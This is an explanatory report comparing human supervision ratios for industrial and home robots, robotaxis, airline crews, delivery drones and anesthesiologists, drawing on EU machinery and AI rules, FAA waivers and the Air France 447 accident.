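A robot arm can pack the wrong bottle into every box for a whole shift without breaking any safety rule. The fence and scanners protect people from the arm but don't check its work. A factory still needs people or failure detectors to do that, though they have minutes rather than fractions of a second to respond.

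Protective stops also create work. After someone opens a gate, a person usually has to check that the cell is empty and press a restart button. If each of 100 arms stopped twice an hour for this reason and each restart took a minute, restarts would keep 3.3 people busy, as many as the requests for help in the earlier fleet of 100 robots. An arm with distance monitoring can resume by itself when the person walks away, which the regulation allows if the restart creates no hazard. Better sensors may therefore save more labor than a better robot policy.

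### A robot that falls when it stops

The stop procedure for most machines ends with cutting the power. The Machinery Regulation normally requires this but allows a monitored stop with the power on where operations need it. But a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut. Digit, a humanoid made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, is 1.75 meters tall and weighs a little less than 65 kilograms, according to Schaeffler's *Welcome aboard Robo*. If its center of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 65 × 9.8 × 0.875 = 560 joules, roughly the energy of a 19-kilogram sack dropped from three meters.

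A robot may still be dangerous after it falls. Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* relays a CBS News interview in which Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warns that a humanoid trying to get up may thrash around and hit someone nearby. A person with a stop button therefore has a difficult choice, because cutting the power ends the thrashing but makes a robot that is still standing fall.

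Existing standards do not cover this hazard. BSI notes that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged robots, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which the text can still change a lot.

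Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will also leave out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part, on installation, is to follow separately. Until these documents exist, the safest solution is to keep people farther from the robot than it can fall, which in practice means using a barrier.

### What European law requires of supervisors

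The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation has specific rules for people who supervise autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts and presumably walking robots in factories. Only the general rules apply to a fixed picking arm.

The regulation defines a supervisor's work as remote surveillance that need not be continuous. If a machine has a supervisory function, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area, and alert them to dangers that require them to intervene. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working.

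Most remote staff elsewhere do more than this. A Waymo agent, for example, can propose a path around an obstacle, which is not on the list. Under the regulation, a person who steers a mobile robot remotely counts as a driver, and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the expected signal fails to arrive in time. California makes a similar distinction between remote assistance and remote driving.

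The regulation requires the machine to carry out its safety functions without relying on the supervisor, even while it follows remote commands. It must work inside a protected zone, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risks require it. These rules do not set how many machines one person may supervise. But a machine may not operate while its supervisory function is inactive, so a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once, however many people are on duty.

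The better-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but the article doesn't specify a reaction time or how many systems one person may oversee. The only staffing number it sets is for certain biometric systems, whose identifications two people must confirm.

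Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this between the companies that supply AI and those that use it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since Uber's test operators knew they had to watch the road and did not always do so.

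Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the high-risk rules apply in full. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
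| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including its rules on supervisors |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 14 applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 14 applies to AI in products such as toys; the equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |

Many robot policies may fall outside these rules even in 2028. The Omnibus counts software as a safety component if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure endangers people or property. A learned system that detects people near a robot clearly qualifies, but a policy that packs bottles behind a fence probably does not, because the fence protects people when the policy fails. Under this reading, the law would require human oversight where there is no barrier and would leave the quality of the work to the company.

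### Figure 02 at BMW: a target without a result

The American company Figure ran its humanoid Figure 02 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation in ten-hour shifts and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

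Figure defined an intervention as a person having to pause or reset the robot, and set a target of zero per shift. It also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It has not published how often people intervened, how accurate the robot was, or how many people watched it. *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* (Torka), which is BMW's account, repeats the production totals and describes the pilot as a success, but also omits intervention figures.

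At three parts per cycle, the published total of 90,000 parts works out to 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over the reported 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, the same work would have taken 700 hours. The other 550 hours may be waiting time on the production line, but they could also include slow cycles, tests or pauses while people helped the robot.

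At that average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles. An accuracy just above 99% would still allow two faulty cycles per shift, and someone or something must correct them. Figure's definition does not count it as an intervention when a worker straightens a part without pausing the robot, so a shift with zero interventions could still include human help.

The cost of supervising such a robot depends on how often a person has to intervene, which the companies did not publish. If each intervention takes two minutes and the supervisor is busy at most 70% of the time, one person could look after 210 robots that each need one intervention per ten-hour shift. At ten interventions per robot, that person could look after 21 robots, and at a hundred, only two. The companies' published figures are compatible with all three cases.

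BMW has since begun testing another humanoid, Hexagon's AEON, at its plant in Leipzig, and planned to start the full pilot there in summer 2026. AEON moves on wheels, but BMW's announcement doesn't say whether it can stand without power. If it can, it won't fall when it stops.

### Digit at Schaeffler: a barrier and a person watching

The robot Digit has worked since early 2025 at a factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, owned by the German car-parts maker Schaeffler. Schaeffler describes Digit's job as loading and unloading a washing machine. Futurism's *Call The Sitter* reports that Digit works eight hours a day in a plexiglass enclosure while an "Agility contractor" watches it, and that it cannot yet detect people.

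Those details come from a Wall Street Journal article. The forum post *Humanoid robots, again* reproduces its headline, "When Humanoid Robots Come to a Small-Town Factory", and its opening lines. Synthetic Steps (2026) quotes a March 18, 2026 message in which Agility credits the reporter John Keilman and describes the deployment as "for real, not a pilot." The retellings differ slightly. The forum post describes a steel cage rather than plexiglass, and Futurism says Digit operates a stamping press. But the retellings agree that a barrier separates the robot from people because it cannot detect them.

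If the barrier is adequate, it prevents injuries without anyone watching, so the contractor is probably there to restart the robot, pick up dropped parts and record failures for Agility's engineers. None of this requires continuous attention, so one person could in principle look after several enclosures. It is unclear from the accounts whether this contractor does.

If Agility pays the contractor who watches the robot, Schaeffler can count a job as automated even though a person stands beside the robot all day. Agility could afford this while it has a few robots to learn from, but not with hundreds. Schaeffler also has an interest in a favorable account of the deployment. Agility announced that Schaeffler had bought a minority stake in the company and intended to use humanoids throughout its own plants.

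### Remote help for warehouse arms

A picking arm behind a fence can hold still while it waits for help, so the person who helps it can work remotely. Plus One Robotics, based in San Antonio, Texas, sells this kind of help to warehouses. When the software cannot determine where to grip a parcel, a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief, marks a suitable spot.

Plus One has advertised that one crew chief can supervise up to 50 robots. The company sells the software and the service, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, and "up to" describes the best case. The ratio is still plausible. If a crew chief is busy at most 70% of the time, each of the 50 robots can get about 50 seconds of help an hour. If each answer takes ten seconds, each robot can request help five times an hour. For an arm that picks 600 parcels an hour, the ratio works if it needs help with at most one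 parcel in 120.

But a remote worker cannot pick up a parcel that has fallen behind the conveyor. Someone on site has to do that, and the 50-to-one ratio does not count them. If each arm drops one parcel an hour and each parcel takes two minutes to retrieve, the 50 arms create 100 minutes of work every hour. At the 70% limit, that work requires three people on the floor in addition to the remote worker, or about 12 robots per person on duty instead of 50.

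### NEO: one remote expert in one home

A home has no fence, no trained staff and no fixed list of objects. 1X takes orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for private homes. The company reduces the physical risk mainly by giving the robot a soft body that weighs 30 kilograms. If the 1.68-meter robot falls over, it releases about 250 joules, less than half as much as Digit would but still enough to hurt a small child.

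NEO's own software can do basic chores. For anything it has not learned, the owner can book an Expert Mode session, in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The robot can still be slow and unsteady under human control. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes an early test in which a person controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

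The expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and admits the expert by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change color while a person is in control. The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on a table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it.

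The owner consents to the session, but a guest or a child may not know what the colored lights mean. According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*, Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers accept a "social contract" because the company cannot improve NEO without their data. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a company statement that owners can opt out of sharing data for training and that 1X does not sell the data. Opting out does not change what the expert sees during a session.

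Booked sessions protect privacy but slow the response. A stuck robotaxi can request help from any operator who is free, while NEO has to wait until its owner lets one connect. If NEO gets stuck with the refrigerator open while nobody is home, the food may spoil before then. The owner can also take control from anywhere with a headset, which avoids involving a stranger but means the owner has to do the operator's work.

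European rules may not add much oversight, because 1X will not deliver outside the United States before 2027 and it is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation's rules for supervisors would cover a home robot. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the original proposal for the regulation excluded household appliances that fall under certain other EU product laws.

### How many experts 10,000 homes would need

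Suppose 10,000 owners each use one hour of Expert Mode a day. One expert controls one robot at a time, so this takes 10,000 hours of work a day, or 70,000 a week. If each expert is on duty 35 hours a week, 1X would need at least 2,000 experts, one for every five homes.

The real number would be higher because experts also need time to connect, rest and wait for late owners. The table assumes that owners' bookings are spread evenly over a 12-hour day.

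| Daily use per home | Share of duty time in sessions | Experts on duty | Experts employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 833 | 2,000 |
| 1 hour | 70% | 1,190 | 2,860 |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 198 | 476 |

A larger fleet would reduce the number of experts per home only slightly, because experts spend nearly all their working time in sessions. Bookings help more, because 1X can offer customers a less busy time when the evening is full. Customers in Europe would also help, because their evening falls during the American working day.

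At this level of use, the subscription does not cover the experts' labor. SMARTmania reports a price of 11,000 Czech koruna (about $500) a month. If an owner uses 30 hours of help a month, that leaves less than $17 per session hour even if the robot cost nothing, and less than $12 per paid hour if experts spend 70% of their time in sessions. If the owner uses only ten minutes a day, the subscription would bring in about $100 per session hour, which could pay for an expert and part of the robot. The business therefore depends on owners needing much less than an hour of help a day, or on experts being able to supervise several robots at once.

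The same calculation applies to Tau Robotics, which rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour and spends $50,000 to make each one. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that technicians supervise the AI and step in when necessary, according to Attack of the Fanboy. A customer said a person had controlled the robot completely. If she is right, each hour of cleaning takes at least an hour of paid human work, and the customer could hire a human cleaner who works faster.

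Koch expects the technicians to become unnecessary around 2028 or 2029, but Børnich told a podcast that remote control "will never disappear", as Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports in Spanish, partly because people will want to use a robot as their own body in a distant place. He also values the sessions as training data. That may justify paying for 2,000 experts while NEO is learning, but each new home adds to the cost and probably doesn't make another hour of dishwashing data more valuable.

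## Aviation: from two pilots per aircraft to many drones per pilot

An airliner carries two pilots even though its autopilot flies most of the trip, while American regulators have allowed one person to oversee up to 100 small drones. Both arrangements depend more on what happens when the software stops working than on how well it flies.

### Two pilots, one flying and one monitoring

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by jets or by aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), a study of whether one pilot could be enough for part of a flight. One pilot flies, mostly by setting the autopilot, while the other watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and checks the first pilot's decisions.

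Robot operators work under few of the rules that govern airline pilots. Pilots need a license, a qualification for each type of aircraft they fly and regular medical examinations. In Europe, they take a simulator check every six months, where they practice handling failures that most of them will never encounter in flight. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. In the United States, a crew of two pilots may fly for at most eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. Longer flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting.

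The Airbus A330 that Air France lost in 2009 had flown about 4,600 hours a year. European law limits a pilot to 900 flight hours in a calendar year, so an aircraft that busy needs at least ten pilots if every flight carries two, or 15 if every flight carries three. By comparison, Waymo has 43 cars per agent on duty, or about nine cars per employee at 4.8 employees per seat.

### Air France 447: a takeover with two pilots at the controls

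On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. A few minutes after the captain left two copilots in the cockpit and went to rest, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot lost the readings it needed and disconnected.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | The aircraft | The crew |
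|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a sudden, false drop in speed | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | Starts to climb | The other copilot announces that they have lost the speeds, then asks him several times to descend |
| 31 s | Shows the correct speed on the left display again | The copilots do not regain control of the flight path |
| 46 s | Sounds a continuous stall warning | The copilot flying sets full power and keeps pulling up |
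| 92 s | Is falling | The other copilot takes the controls, and the first takes them back without saying so |
| 97 s | Falls at 10,000 feet a minute; the stall warning stops a few seconds later | The captain returns |
| About 2 min 10 s | Sounds the stall warning again | The copilot flying pushes the nose down |
| 4 min 23 s | Hits the ocean | |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but nobody kept it down long enough to recover, and everyone on board died.

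The copilot took the controls at once, far faster than the average driver in a takeover experiment, but he did not understand the situation. The sensor fault made the left display wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft had been flying steadily, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine power. Neither copilot called for that procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but AVweb reports that neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

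The pilots also got little practice at work. The copilot at the controls had logged 368 flight hours in the previous six months, but only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. On long flights, the autopilot does nearly all of the flying in between. A robot operator who takes over once a month will have the same problem, and will get even less practice as the policy improves.

The second pilot helped as a monitor by noticing the climb and objecting to it. But he also read out the warning messages in a disorganized way and gave up control almost as soon as he had taken it. Two people need a rule about who is in control that is as clear as the one in HELP, the laboratory system with twelve robots. HELP avoids this kind of contest by letting the teleoperator's commands always override the policy's.

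The captain arrived after 97 seconds, much as a remote operator joins a robot already in trouble. A few seconds later, the stall warning stopped, and it stayed silent in the deepest part of the stall because the software treated the very low speed readings as invalid. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A robot's failure detector could mislead its operator in the same way if it goes quiet when a camera fails, so its display should distinguish "no failure detected" from "no usable data".

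### Can one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so a long flight could do without its third pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout. The study also covered flying with a single pilot for the whole flight, which is a more distant prospect.

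Rutten and colleagues drew on industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and failures. Each solo period lasted 150 minutes, including the time to wake and brief the resting pilot.

In normal flight, the lone pilots had, if anything, too little to do. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Drowsiness matters more when there is no second pilot to notice it. In an older study that simulated subtle incapacitation, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that would detect it as well. Cameras can measure how often the eyes close, but a colleague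 can also notice sweating or an illogical command, and ask about it.

The sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time. Under the manufacturers' concept, the pilot waits until the grogginess has passed, but most participants in the A350 experiment found this hard to do, and several thought a fixed waiting time was unrealistic.

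Working alone also removes the cross-check. During a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. Waiting helped with the tunnel robot, which could sometimes free itself, but a sick passenger's condition may get worse, and the second pilot needs time before they can help.

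In one result that favored the proposal, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operation. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot had already woken up and returned to the cockpit when the fire began, so it did not test the hardest case, a fire that starts while that pilot is asleep. Toilet breaks were also an obstacle, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, which is less than the 150-minute period.

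Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that solo flight is dangerous. The manufacturers had not disclosed how their planned cockpit systems would work, so nobody could test whether the systems could replace the second pilot. The burden of proof decided the outcome, because anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to show that flights would be as safe as with the existing crew. Robotaxi companies do not face that test for remote staff, since there is no earlier crew of remote assistants to compare against.

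The savings are doubtful too. Without the third pilot, an aircraft that flies 4,600 hours a year would need about five fewer pilots on staff. But Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on flying hours, and they found no sign that regulators would.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA decided to wait for more research and new technology. EASA now wants to introduce systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload in two-pilot cockpits, and to consider smaller crews only after the systems have proved their benefit there. A robot company could similarly run a failure detector for some months while people still watch every robot, count the failures that the detector and the people each miss, and only then reduce the number of watchers.

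### From one drone per pilot to 100

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) basic rules for small drones, known as Part 107, allow a pilot to fly one drone at a time, within sight. A pilot needs a waiver to fly several at once or to fly beyond sight. A company that delivers packages beyond the pilot's sight also needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, as the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains.

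Regulators granted exceptions gradually. In 2020, police in Chula Vista, California, received the first waiver to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight in emergencies, and the model later spread to more than 600 agencies (DroneXL, 2026). The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* of December 2021 cleared the way for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, to go from two drones per pilot to eight in Christiansburg, Virginia.

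The evidence for the higher ratios since then varies in quality. The best is the text of two FAA waivers, the *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing and the *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for its competitor Zipline. Zipline (2026) lists a higher ratio among the "key enabling approvals" for its American deliveries, but on a company slide that omits the conditions. The figure for Wing in Australia comes from Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. The sources for inspection and police drones are company announcements: The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023) and *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* by Player and Stoltz, who work for the drone maker Skydio.

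| Operator | Date | Drones per pilot | Use and main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, Virginia | December 2021 | 8 | Delivery |
| Percepto | November 2023 | 30 | Inspection and monitoring |
| Las Vegas police | September 2025 | 4 | Police work |
| Wing | September 2025 | 100 | Observers watch the sky; no paid delivery beyond the pilot's sight |
| Zipline | November 2025 | 10 | Closed areas with observers; no paid delivery |
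| Zipline, US deliveries | Listed in May 2026 | 100 | Conditions not given |
| Wing, Australia | Not stated | 50 | Delivery |

Wing's waiver lets one pilot run 100 drones only if there are enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around every drone in flight. If 100 drones flew from ten sites and each site needed two observers, the operation would need one pilot and 20 observers at a time, or fewer than five drones per person. Commercial deliveries have different approvals, and some no longer require observers. Zipline says it got this permission in 2023, with an onboard system that watches for other aircraft instead.

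These ratios are also upper limits on how many drones a pilot may have in the air at once, so an approval for 100 does not show that anyone has ever supervised 100. Wing expected about 100 flights a day in Christiansburg. If each lasted ten minutes and they were spread over ten hours, fewer than two drones would be in the air on average. Zipline makes about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide. If each flight takes half an hour, about 63 drones are in the air on average across all the countries where it operates.

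AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a plan for up to 75 sites, each with up to 24 drones making up to 400 deliveries a day. At those maximums, if each flight took ten minutes and the sites operated 12 hours a day, about 417 of the 1,800 drones would be in the air on average. Wing would need 53 pilots on duty if each oversaw eight airborne drones, or five if each oversaw 100. Five pilots would amount to 360 drones per pilot if one counted the whole fleet, as Waymo's published figures do for cars.

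### What a pilot does with 100 drones

The pilot of a delivery drone rarely steers it. Under Wing's waiver, staff plan each route in advance as a series of points, and the drone follows them automatically, but the pilot may fly by hand if necessary. The control station must show each drone's position, altitude, speed, battery and signal strength. It must also alert the pilot if a drone performs badly, leaves its permitted area, loses its connection or meets an intruder. The waiver does not list live video among the required information. Rupprecht Law reproduces FAA conditions under which the pilot sends commands through the control station, monitors the drone's health and has final responsibility for the flight.

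Regulators have lowered the qualifications they require of pilots as the number of drones per pilot has risen. In 2021 the FAA let UPS use drone pilots without a commercial pilot certificate (AIN, 2021). UPS later planned to move its pilots to a center in Kentucky and have them fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio from there, according to an FAA exemption. Australia's regulator, CASA, tells the public in *Drone delivery services* that the companies always have a licensed pilot "at the helm", though that pilot may oversee 50 aircraft.

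Experiments on supervising several drones have found limits well below 100. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated military drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. Automatic sound alerts and an autopilot both lowered workload and improved performance, but only the autopilot improved the search for targets. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. They coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did markedly worse with 16. In Cummings and Mitchell's later experiment with four drones, the longest delays came from problems the operator had not noticed.

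People in the military experiments had to find targets, change plans and meet deadlines, so their results do not carry over directly to delivery. A pilot who is busy at most 70% of the time can give each of 100 drones 25 seconds an hour, or about four seconds per ten-minute flight. That is enough if nearly all flights need no attention. The 100 drones would make 600 flights an hour, and the pilot could spend two minutes each on 21 of them, or one flight in 29. The military experiments took far more of each person's time per vehicle.

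The same reasoning probably explains why the Las Vegas police are allowed to fly only four drones per pilot. The number of drones per pilot depends at least as much on the work left for the pilot as on the autopilot. An officer following a suspect has to watch the camera images and decide where the drone should go next, whereas a package delivery doesn't need anyone to watch it.

### Part 108: from pilots to flight coordinators

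The FAA wants to replace these case-by-case permissions with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It published the proposal in August 2025. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final rule was due by law on December 7, 2026, and the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since July 10. The FAA had not published the final rule by the start of December.

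The proposal drops the remote pilot as the central figure. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of the company's flights, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company and the design of the aircraft, which is roughly where it already lies for robotaxis.

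The final rule may not differ much from the proposal. The transport department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said in July that the public version was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). Wing is concerned that the new rule could take away approvals it already has, and its first demand is that operations with existing approval be allowed to continue (Nagle, 2025, *A rule for the future*).

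Drones must currently give way to crewed aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments on the proposal concerned this change, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The change matters for staffing because a coordinator with 100 drones cannot look out for a low-flying helicopter, so either the drone has to detect the helicopter or the helicopter has to broadcast its position.

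### Why regulators accept these ratios

Four conditions make the high ratios defensible, and the pilot's alertness is not one of them.

Delivery drones usually fly below 400 feet, where few crewed aircraft go. Wing and Zipline share their planned routes over Dallas to keep their drones apart, according to 50skyshades' *FAA Approves First Commercial Drone Flights Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Wing says its main protection is avoiding conflicts before takeoff, with detection in flight as a second layer.

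The routes are also fixed in advance, so software can check them against obstacles and other flights before takeoff. Wing's waiver forbids its drones from lingering over people or traffic.

A drone's small size only partly reduces the danger if it falls. Zipline's newer drone weighs 55 pounds and hovers at 300 feet, according to DroneXL's *Zipline*. A fall from that height would release about 22,000 joules, roughly forty times the energy released when the humanoid robot Digit topples over. The low weight helps mainly by making it practical to fit a parachute. As of DroneXL's November 2026 update, the parachute had opened twice over Texas within six weeks.

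The most important condition is that a drone can end its flight without help. A drone that loses its connection must follow a planned route to restore the connection and then a set procedure, such as returning or landing. Wing's waiver also requires an independent system on each drone that can bring it down safely inside the permitted area if the normal controls fail. A fault in one drone must not affect the others.

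Because the drones can return by themselves, the pilot does not have to decide for each one when they all run into trouble at once. If a thunderstorm reached all 100 drones and each needed a 30-second decision, the last decision would come after 50 minutes, and that drone's battery might be empty before then. Waymo's cars had no equivalent fallback during the San Francisco blackout, and they waited at intersections for an answer.

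The number of ground staff per drone does not fall in the same way as the number of pilots. The FAA requires Wing to find and secure any drone that comes down, and Zipline's staff pack the orders for its long-range model. If automatic landings became common, retrieving the drones could take more work than supervising them.

### Which ground robots meet the same conditions

| Condition | Robotaxi | Picking arm behind a fence | Humanoid in a home |
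|---|---|---|---|
| Space of its own | No | Yes | No |
| Harmless if it fails | No, it weighs about two tons | Mostly, because the fence keeps people away | Only partly; it can fall on someone |
| Path known in advance | The streets, but not the movements | The task, but not the movements | Usually neither |
| Safe ending without help | Often, but it may block the road | Yes, if the gripper holds the object | Not reliably |

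The fenced arm is most like a delivery drone, so Plus One's claim of up to 50 robots per remote worker is believable on safety grounds. Robotaxis have a ratio similar to Wing's in Australia but meet fewer of the conditions, so they rely much more on software that can handle traffic and on a remote agent who responds promptly. A humanoid at home has almost none of a drone's advantages, so an approval for 100 drones doesn't justify having one person oversee 100 humanoids.

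The four conditions do not cover the difference in the software. Engineers write most of a drone's autopilot by hand. It compares the drone's position with the next point on the route and calculates how to adjust the motors. Some companies add learned parts, particularly for recognizing obstacles, but these do not usually decide where the drone goes. Engineers therefore know the main faults in advance, and sensors can measure them. For example, sensors can detect when a drone has left its permitted area, and the alert the pilot gets is nearly always correct.

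A learned policy can fail while every sensor reads normal, so a fenced robot arm that packs the wrong bottles may meet all four conditions and still need much more human attention than a drone. The drone ratios are therefore a better guide to how many people are needed for safety than to how many are needed to check the robot's work.

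## Medicine: supervision ratios in anesthesia and the surgeon at the robot

One pilot can oversee 100 delivery drones partly because each drone can end its flight without help. A patient under general anesthesia has no comparable safe state, yet American hospitals let one anesthesiologist direct anesthesia for up to four operations at once. Researchers have compared patient outcomes across these ratios, but nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for robot fleets.

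### One doctor, up to four operating rooms

The limit of four comes from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Under CMS's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022), Medicare pays a physician for directing two to four anesthesia cases at the same time only if the physician does seven things for each patient:

- examines the patient beforehand
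- prescribes the anesthesia plan
- takes part personally in the most demanding steps, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them up
- makes sure that a qualified person carries out the other steps
- checks on the patient at frequent intervals
- stays physically present and available for emergencies
- provides the necessary care afterward

A nurse anesthetist, an anesthesiologist assistant or a doctor in training stays with each patient while the anesthesiologist moves between rooms, so four operations have five anesthesia staff. The equivalent for robots would be one watcher beside each arm and an expert who moves between four watchers. Waymo's 43 cars per agent is a different kind of ratio, because the cars have no other human supervisor.

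Medicare's four-case limit is also a condition for payment, not a measured safety limit. *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, describes medical direction as a billing distinction. A doctor who oversees more than four cases bills for "medical supervision" instead, according to the insurer Priority Health's *Anesthesia services*. Twenty-seven states have opted out of Medicare's requirement that a physician supervise nurse anesthetists, according to *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs* (2026), from the nurse anesthetists' association AANA.

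### When several patients need the doctor at once

*Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to count how often patients needed an anesthesiologist at the same time. The critical moments it counted included putting a patient to sleep, removing the breathing tube, turning the patient over, and prolonged problems with oxygen or blood pressure. It assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room. The table gives the share of days on which there would have been too few anesthesiologists for at least five minutes.

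| Rooms per anesthesiologist | Whole day | After 8 a.m. | After 8 a.m., including cover for staff breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

Most of the shortages came at the start of the day, when many rooms began their first operation at the same time. Each first patient needed the anesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes. If one anesthesiologist covers two rooms and both patients are ready at 7:30, the second patient waits 22 minutes, and with four rooms the last patient waits 66 minutes.

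Medical problems such as low oxygen made up only about 15% of the critical minutes. The rest came from planned steps, so a hospital can remove much of the overlap by staggering the first operations or by adding anesthesiologists early in the morning. A warehouse that starts all its arms at once creates a similar peak and could also stagger them. Both still need spare staff for emergencies, which can't be scheduled.

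The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected strongly to the study. Abouleish and Stead, writing for one of its committees, argued that Epstein and Dexter had found "overlaps" rather than lapses in care, because the records do not show what the doctors did. Often the second operation starts late. The society's officers added that no regulation requires a doctor to stay for the full 22 minutes. Both objections are fair, and the percentages are best read as how often someone would have to wait or a doctor would have to leave early. Epstein and Dexter replied that the officers themselves described anesthesiologists deciding every day which case to start first, which implies that such waits are common.

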